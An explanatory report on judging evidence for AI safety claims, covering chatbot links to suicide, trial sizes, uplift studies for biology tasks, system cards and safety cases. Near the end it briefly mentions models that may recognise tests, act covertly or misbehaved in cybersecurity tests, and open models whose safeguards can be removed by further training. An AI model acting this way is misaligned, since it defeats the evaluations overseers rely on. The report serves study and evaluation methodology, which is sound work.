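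A collection of such cases cannot show how often chatbots cause harm. If ten million Americans talked to a harmless chatbot every week, about 1,400 of them would die by suicide in a year anyway, and many would have talked to it shortly before. We would therefore expect to find a few dozen transcripts of conversations that preceded a suicide whether the chatbot caused no deaths or hundreds. Court records also rarely include people whom a chatbot talked out of suicide. Case reports can establish cause across a population when the outcome almost never occurs without the exposure, but suicide and psychosis are not that rare without chatbots.

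Press coverage also filters which cases become known. *Mass Media Narratives of Psychiatric Adverse Events Associated With Generative AI Chatbots* found at least three suicides or suicide attempts in which relatives or clinicians believed a chatbot had played a part. The review advises caution because its evidence comes from journalists' accounts, not clinical measurements.

OpenAI's reply to the states is also weak, because it relies on an average that could hide a small group of heavy users. The company says that teenagers spend under 15 minutes a day on ChatGPT on average. If 99 percent of them spent 10 minutes and 1 percent spent six hours, the average would be 13.5 minutes.

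### National suicide rates

If chatbots caused many deaths, they should eventually raise national figures, but partial adoption dilutes the effect:

change in the national rate = share of people who use chatbots this way × change in their risk

If a tenth of the population uses chatbots for emotional support and their suicide risk rises by 10 percent, the national suicide rate rises by 1 percent, from 14 to 14.14 per 100,000. That would be about 480 more deaths a year in the United States. Suicide rates often move by more than 1 percent from year to year for other reasons, so nobody could detect the change. Doubling the risk for the 1 percent of people who use chatbots most heavily would be just as hard to detect.

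National suicide trends can still rule out a catastrophe. If half the population used chatbots for support and this doubled their suicide risk, the national rate would rise by half, unless something else sharply reduced it at the same time. Comparing countries or age groups that adopted chatbots at different speeds would help a little, although their suicide rates also diverge for reasons unrelated to AI.

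### Measuring something more common instead

Researchers often replace a rare outcome with a *proxy*, a more common outcome that they expect to move with it. To detect a 10 percent change in an outcome that affects 14 people in 100,000 a year, a trial would need about 11 million people in each group. If the outcome affected 600 in 100,000, the trial would need about 250,000 in each group. For a score measured for everyone, such as a rating of the strength of suicidal thoughts, a few hundred may be enough.

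The proxy is useful only if changing it changes the outcome that matters. *A Digital Therapeutic Intervention for Inpatients With Elevated Suicide Risk* reports a trial of an app that delivers a recognised suicide prevention treatment to psychiatric patients. The app led to a lasting reduction in suicidal thoughts, which would have looked like success if the trial had recorded nothing else, but it had no effect on the time to a first suicide attempt. The researchers stopped the trial early because it was unlikely to show an effect on attempts, and they say it was too small to detect a difference in deaths.

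OpenAI's evidence on its safeguards measures the chatbot's replies, so it is less directly connected to deaths. On a test set of more than 1,000 difficult conversations about suicide and self-harm, an updated GPT-5 met the company's standards 91 percent of the time, up from 77 percent for the earlier version. Clinicians found 52 percent fewer undesired replies on these subjects from the new model than from GPT-4o, though they agreed with each other only 71 to 77 percent of the time across all topics. Better replies presumably help, but these figures can't show whether fewer users harmed themselves.

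### Releasing a safeguard in stages

A company that introduces a safeguard gradually could learn more about its effect by choosing at random which users get it first. In September 2025, OpenAI set out improvements for the next 120 days, including sending some sensitive conversations to a more careful model, according to Axios' *OpenAI to safeguard ChatGPT for teens and people in crisis* (2025). OpenAI later reported that replies that fell short of its standards on suicide and self-harm had dropped by about 65 percent as it released the changes. This figure compares replies before and after the changes, whereas releasing them to randomly chosen users first would have allowed an experiment.

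Detecting a 10 percent change in suicide deaths within 120 days would take about 32 million ordinary users in each group. But a safeguard matters mainly to people in distress, whose risk is much higher. If 1 percent of them would die by suicide within a year, a deliberately high guess, about 450,000 people in each group would be enough. A service with 600 million weekly users that flagged 0.15 percent of them, OpenAI's rate, would find enough people for both groups in one week. If the true risk were 0.2 percent, each group would need five times as many people.

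The design has limits that a larger sample can't fix. It measures the effect of adding the safeguard to a chatbot that people already use, so a safeguard could prevent deaths while the chatbot as a whole still caused more than it prevented. Withholding protection that probably works is also hard to justify, except during the weeks when the company could not have given it to everyone. OpenAI generally can't know which of its users have died.

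### What a developer would have to share

An independent body could partly solve the last problem by confidentially matching a developer's accounts with death records and giving researchers only the combined results. For a randomised release, the developer would also need to share when, and in what order, accounts received the safeguard.

Researchers could use the same records to run a *case-control study*, which compares the chatbot use of people who died by suicide with that of living people of the same age, sex and region. If a fifth of the living group uses a chatbot for support, about 530 deaths and as many living people would be enough to detect 50 percent higher odds of suicide among users. Detecting 10 percent higher odds would take about 10,500 of each. These numbers are feasible because researchers wouldn't have to follow the millions of people who survive.

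A developer could also publish how many people in each age group use its chatbot for hours a day, since an average doesn't show how many such users there are. To make counts of distressed users comparable over time, it would have to keep its definitions fixed and let clinicians check a random sample of conversations, including ones its detector did not flag. OpenAI says its future measurements may not be comparable with past ones.

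A case-control study would still not be randomised, and people may turn to a chatbot because they are already in crisis. Detailed logs would help to distinguish these cases from ones where chatbot use contributed to the crisis, by showing whether heavy use began before or after the first signs of distress. Medical records could date some of those signs independently, but many people tell nobody else about their distress, so the first recorded sign may be in the chatbot conversation.

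## Judging a safety claim that rests on a net effect

AI developers publish estimates of how much their models could help people do dangerous things, and they use these estimates to decide whether and how to release a model. A company that calls a model safe based on these estimates may mean that it does more good than harm, that it adds little to what people could already do, or that nobody has found any harm. Any of these can be true while the others are false. A chatbot that gives dangerous medical advice as often as its rivals adds little, but it may still do more harm than good. If it has few users, any harm may also have gone unnoticed.

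### What each claim requires

| Claim | Evidence that would support it | Evidence that falls short |
|---|---|---|
| It does more good than harm | Gains and losses for everyone affected, against the same comparison world, with stated weights | A measured benefit and a list of precautions |
| It adds little to what was already available | An upper limit on the added risk that lies below a margin set in advance | A difference that could be due to chance |
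| No harm has been found | A search that would probably have found any harm large enough to matter | An absence of complaints |

The claim of more good than harm needs the most evidence, because it depends on every part of a net effect, including the weights. An earlier risk report by Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, has a section on the benefits of the company's work as well as chapters on the risks. Readers can weigh the benefits against the risks only if someone states how much benefit would make up for a given amount of risk, as with the break-even weight for the poster designers.

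A finding of no harm depends on where people looked. The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* (2026) reports that Anthropic's filters against help with biological weapons did not run on those chats between May 2025 and April 2026. A count of what the filters caught would have missed any misuse there. Anthropic (2026) also publishes cases of misuse it has disrupted, most recently from December 2025 to August 2026. It picks the most notable and novel cases, so they show that misuse happens but not how often. A search can also miss harm because it covers too few people, as with trials too small to include a single suicide.

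### Marginal risk

Kapoor, Bommasani and colleagues (2024), in *On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models*, gave the first full statement of how to assess marginal risk. They were writing about open models, which anyone can download, modify and run without the developer's supervision. Their method has six steps:

1. Name the threat, the people who might carry it out and their resources.
2. Estimate the risk that exists without open models.
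3. Describe the existing defences.
4. Look for evidence that open models add to the risk.
5. Ask how easily people could defend against the addition.
6. State the assumptions and uncertainties.

"On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models" applied its framework for assessing added risk to seven earlier studies of misuse and found the analysis incomplete in six. Its own analysis concluded that open models added considerable risk of fake sexual images of real people, because someone with no editing skill could now make them and the defences were weak. It found that open models added little to the risk from automated searches for software flaws, because attackers already had tools for this and defenders could use the new models too.

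Kapoor and colleagues acknowledge that their method does not weigh benefits against added risk or count what people lose when a developer holds a model back. It also covers only threats that someone has thought of. A low marginal risk alone therefore does not justify a release.

### Trials with and without AI

Researchers can measure part of the marginal risk by asking people to attempt a task and randomly choosing who may use AI. The improvement due to AI is often called *uplift*. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) reports the largest public trial of this kind in a physical laboratory. Over eight weeks in the summer of 2025, 153 people with little laboratory experience worked alone on five tasks that represent parts of making a virus. All could use the internet, and 77 could also use the leading chatbots from Anthropic,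 Google and OpenAI, with the safety filters off. The staff who judged the results did not know who had used a chatbot.

Four people with chatbots (5.2 percent) completed the three core tasks, compared with five people without them (6.6 percent). The ratio of the two rates is 0.79, with a 95 percent confidence interval from 0.24 to 2.62, so the data are consistent with chatbots greatly reducing the success rate or more than doubling it. The researchers had planned for success rates of 40.4 and 18.8 percent. With the low rates they observed, they had only about a 36 percent chance of detecting a doubling of the odds.

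Hong and colleagues then pooled all five tasks, an analysis they had not planned in advance. They estimated that chatbots made success on a typical task 1.42 times as likely, with an interval from 0.74 to 2.62. People with chatbots were also ahead at 21 of the 22 monitored steps. The steps are not independent, since anyone who reaches a late step has passed the earlier ones, but this is still reasonable evidence of a modest benefit.

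A claim that chatbots add little needs a much larger trial than that of Hong and colleagues, which had groups of 76 and 77 people. If chatbots made no difference and 6.6 percent of each group succeeded, researchers would need about 460 people per group for an 80 percent chance that the confidence interval excluded a doubling of the success rate. To exclude a 50 percent rise in that rate, they would need about 1,350 per group.

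The trial may also understate what a determined person could do. Participants had only four hours of training in using chatbots, and 40 percent of the chatbot group never uploaded an image for the chatbot to examine. Hong and colleagues say their results may not be suitable as a worst-case estimate. But the researchers supplied the laboratory and materials and split the work into separate tasks, so success in the trial falls well short of being able to make a weapon.

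An earlier pilot, *Measuring skill-based uplift from AI in a real biological laboratory* (2025), compared ChatGPT o1 plus the internet with the internet alone but was too small to produce a statistically significant result. Brent and McKelvey (2025), in *Contemporary Foundation AI Models Increase Biological Weapons Risk*, argue that safety assessments give false reassurance when they assume hands-on skill is a strong barrier. Their examples include a Norwegian ultranationalist who carried out the complex chemistry needed to build a bomb. That case shows that the barrier can fail, but measuring how often it does requires a trial.

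Even a perfect trial would measure only one part of the risk:

expected number of successes = number of people who try × chance that each succeeds

Participants try because researchers ask them to. If a chatbot made each attempt 1.4 times as likely to succeed and also led twice as many people to try, there would be 2.8 times as many successes. A developer that monitors its users could instead lead fewer people to try by deterring some of them.

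### Why "little added" goes out of date

Whether a model adds little risk depends on what the developer compares it with. The table shows hypothetical probabilities that a novice completes a dangerous task with each of four successive models.

| Tool | Chance of success | Compared with the previous tool | Compared with web search |
|---|---|---|---|
| Web search | 4% | | |
| Model A | 5% | 1.25 times | 1.25 times |
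| Model B | 6.5% | 1.30 times | 1.63 times |
| Model C | 8.5% | 1.31 times | 2.13 times |
| Model D | 11% | 1.29 times | 2.75 times |

If the developer accepts any model that raises the chance by less than a third over the previous one, it will release all four, although Model D makes success nearly three times as likely as web search does. Rival developers can create the same problem. If two companies release equally capable models on the same day, each can truthfully say that its model adds nothing to what the other offers, even though the two releases together account for the whole increase in risk. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Risk Report*, praises Anthropic's August 2026 report for giving both the absolute risk and the marginal risk given that other developers exist.

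A comparison with the previous model also leaves out changes in use. OpenAI says GPT-6 Astra responds more safely to difficult requests than GPT-5.6 Sol. If a new model gave a third fewer unsafe replies per request but people sent it twice as many requests, the total number of unsafe replies would rise by a third.

The internet is no longer a fixed baseline for comparison, because by 2025 an ordinary search already included AI. Hong and colleagues had to block AI summaries in search engines for the group without chatbots. A trial that left the summaries on would find a smaller effect, because it would measure something different, which is how much a chatbot adds to a search engine that already includes AI.

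Models can change quickly after a study ends. The 2024 finding of little added risk from automated searches for software flaws rested on the assumptions that defenders would keep better access to the newest tools and that improving models would not tip the balance towards attackers. In 2026, OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra, its first model at the "Critical" level of cybersecurity capability, a category the company defines itself (OpenAI, 2026). Astra is not an open model, so this does not refute the earlier finding, but anyone relying on that finding today would need to check it again.

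A model can also become more dangerous after release. *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (2026) notes that others can weaken an open model's safeguards by training it further. It adds that most evaluations still lack a systematic comparison with existing tools.

### What developers' system cards measure

A *system card* is a developer's published report on a model's abilities and safety tests. When Anthropic released Claude Opus 4, it added protections because it could no longer confidently rule out that the model would help people with basic science training develop weapons. OpenAI made a similar decision about ChatGPT agent, treating it as highly capable in biology and chemistry without definitive evidence that it was. Both companies accepted the burden of extra safeguards because they could not show that their models would add little risk.

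Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1, the same model with stricter and looser safeguards, uses two thresholds. The company treats the model as able to significantly help people with basic technical training make known weapons, but judges that it cannot replace the rare experts needed to develop new weapons. Specialists rated the model's help from 0 to 4, where 4 means insights that few experts in the world could provide. The biologists' median rating was 2, and nobody gave it a 4. Two chemists compared it to a knowledgeable expert, while a third gave it 0.

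The company also ran an exercise in which five teams planned a defence against an imaginary crop disease. Each team paired a biologist with someone skilled at using AI, and two of the biologists were specialists in plant disease. The graders could not reliably tell the specialist teams' plans from the others, and the best non-specialist team outscored a specialist team on every measure. Anthropic agrees that the non-specialists largely made up for their lack of expertise. It still judges that the model can't replace rare experts, because the model seldom has new ideas and makes mistakes that take an expert to catch.

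All five teams had the model, so the exercise can't show how much it narrowed the gap between non-specialists and specialists. Suppose non-specialists score 75 with the model and specialists score 80. If they would have scored 30 and 70 without it, the model narrowed the gap from 40 points to 5. If both would have scored 70 without it, there was no gap to narrow. Adding a group of non-specialists and a group of specialists, both working without AI, would settle this.

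Without such groups, developers ask people to guess how much the model helped. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Fable and Mythos 5.2*, quotes the November 2026 system card for Mythos 5.2. Graders estimated that reproducing the teams' work without the model would take 15 working days, up from 8.4 for Claude Opus 5.5. In one exercise, 13 of 16 participants said they could not have finished in 16 hours without the model.

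People's guesses about how much a chatbot helps are unreliable. In Hong and colleagues' trial, people without chatbots became more convinced over the weeks that chatbots would have helped them, while people with chatbots became less convinced that they had. Mowshowitz agrees that the new model does not cross the higher threshold, but asks Anthropic to clarify what number would have crossed it.

### A checklist

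| Question | How a study can fail | Symptom |
|---|---|---|
| Does the outcome measure safety, or only traffic and output? | It counts something that can stay the same while people come to harm | The conclusion is about people's safety, but the data are about visits, posts or test scores |
| Is the comparison world the right one? | It compares a model with its predecessor when the decision is whether to have such models at all | The comparison changes with each release, or nobody names it |
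| Could the study have found the harm? | It has too few people, ends too soon or leaves out those most at risk | The interval includes harms that nobody would accept |
| Were spillovers possible? | The AI system also changes the comparison group | The comparison group moves sharply after the launch |
| Does the sign survive other specifications? | The result depends on one choice of method | Switching from numbers to percentages removes or reverses it |
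| Which model generation did the researchers test? | The claim covers a newer model or different safeguards | The claim gives a product name but no version or date |
| Who held the data? | Someone with a stake in the result chose what to count | Outsiders cannot recalculate the figure |

A product can change while keeping its name, so it matters which version was tested. In August 2026 Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026) announced a change after which biology questions switched users to a weaker model about 85 percent less often. A trial of Fable 5 in July would therefore have tested a different product. Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) again describes one underlying model with two levels of safeguards, so a claim about what Fable's users can do doesn't automatically apply to the organisations that have Mythos.

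An outside reader can catch mistakes in a developer's data. METR (2026), an organisation that evaluates AI models, reviewed Anthropic's February 2026 risk report and found that the company had counted a missing answer in a staff survey as a "no". METR also recommended a bigger sample, because each answer matters more in a small survey.

### The checklist applied

The natural experiments in earlier sections measured visits, posts, sales, trading or output. All of them fail the first question as evidence about safety. The table therefore gives the most serious of their other problems, with the opening words of the section that describes each one.

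| Event and outcome | Study | Section | Main problem |
|---|---|---|---|
| Google News closes in Spain; newspaper visits | Calzada and Gil | How the same AI output | Tested lists of links, not AI summaries |
| Google News drops Associated Press articles; clicks to news sites | Chiou and Tucker | How the same AI output | Restoring the articles had a much larger effect than removing them |
| Google shortens German excerpts; visits | Calzada and Gil | How the same AI output | Readers still saw shorter excerpts, so the contrast was small |
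| Italy blocks ChatGPT; programmers' output | Kreitmeir and Raschky; Bonabi and colleagues | Choosing whose outcome | The effect on beginners changed sign between studies |
| ChatGPT outages; share trading | Cheng and colleagues | Choosing whose outcome | Measured two hours without a familiar tool |
| AI Overviews launch; Wikipedia traffic | Khosravi and Yoganarasimhan | Before-and-after comparisons | The loss was 15 or 5 percent, mostly depending on the method |
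| ChatGPT launches; Wikipedia traffic | Reeves and colleagues | Before-and-after comparisons | Could not distinguish a substantial loss from a small gain |
| ChatGPT launches; Stack Overflow posts | del Rio-Chanona and colleagues | Testing the comparison group | The comparison expired as chatbots improved at mathematics |
| ChatGPT launches; Reddit posts | Ibrahim and Zaki | Testing the comparison group | Could reliably detect only falls of about 14 percent |
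| Stock-image site accepts AI images; sales | Goldberg and Lam | Spillovers in markets | Artists may have moved to the comparison markets |
| NovelAI adds an image generator; uploads to Pixiv | Kim, Jin and Lee | Spillovers in markets | Viewers may have moved to comics |
| Hackers leak NovelAI's model; art commissions | Zhang, Yuan and Xiong | Spillovers in markets | Relied on a single comparison category |
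| Google extends AI Overviews; Reddit comments | Zhang, Cui and Zhang | Telling substitution | Summaries may have harmed the comparison communities |
| Communities ban AI answers; questions asked | Ma and colleagues | Telling substitution | Moderators chose to ban, and only 15 communities did |
| ChatGPT launches; freelance job posts | Teutloff and colleagues | Telling substitution | One freelancer's gain may be another's loss |
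| Claim that Mythos 5.1 cannot replace rare experts | Anthropic | Judging a safety claim | No group worked without the model |

Anthropic's claim also has weaknesses on other questions. Plans and ratings are more direct measures of safety than web traffic, but they are still several steps from an attack. Mythos 5.1 scored 0.58 on a test of virology knowledge, while human experts averaged 0.22. But the trial by Hong and colleagues suggests that strong test scores can overstate how much a model helps a novice in the laboratory.

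Small differences between models also depend on the version of the test. Mythos 5 scored slightly above Opus 5 on the updated virology test (0.59 against 0.55) but slightly below it on the old version (0.56 against 0.59). Anthropic does not consider these differences meaningful. Most of the human testers used an earlier copy of Mythos 5.1 without its safeguards, which is the right choice for estimating what a malicious user could do with the model. Anthropic ran most of its evaluations in-house. It replaced the model with version 5.2 about ten weeks later.

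### Using the evidence in a safety case

A *safety case* is a structured argument, with evidence for each step, that a system is safe enough for a stated use. Operators of nuclear plants and offshore oil platforms have long written them for regulators. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) has a similar form. Its chapter on misalignment (AI systems acting against their developers' intentions) contains eight numbered claims, including that the models are unlikely to be good at acting covertly and that the company's list of threats is sufficient. The chapter also lists limitations, such as that models may recognise tests more often than the company believes.

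The strength of such an argument depends on how likely its steps are to fail together. Suppose a developer thinks its model has a 30 percent chance of giving dangerous help and its safeguards have a 10 percent chance of failing. If the two are unrelated, the chance of both is 3 percent. But a model that is good enough to be dangerous may also be better at helping people get past the safeguards. Without knowing how the two are related, the developer can only say that the chance of both is between 0 and 10 percent, by the same arithmetic that bounds the fraction of people harmed.

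A randomised trial can support a numerical claim in a safety case, but only for the people and models it tested. Hong and colleagues' pooled estimate could support the claim that mid-2025 chatbots made novices at most about 2.6 times as likely to succeed at a typical task, but not a safety case that needs the ratio to stay below 1.5.

The natural experiments are more useful for showing how much people rely on a system. The fall in posts on Stack Overflow suggests that many programmers now ask a chatbot instead of a community that could correct a wrong answer. A regulator can't tell from this how often the chatbot is wrong, but it means the chatbot's mistakes reach more people who have no second opinion.

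Weak evidence can reasonably justify adding safeguards more easily than removing them. An expert's guess that a model saves weeks of work may justify a precaution, but a guess that it saves nothing is a poor reason to remove one. Incidents can also lower confidence in a safety case even if the model hasn't changed. Anthropic has raised its rating of the risk of catastrophic harm from misalignment from very low to low, partly because its models had misbehaved in cybersecurity tests.

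A safety case that relies on marginal risk should also give the date of its comparison and list the changes that would require a new comparison. *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* recommends setting such triggers explicitly. They might include a new model, a rival's release, a change to the safeguards, or evidence that users have found a way around them.
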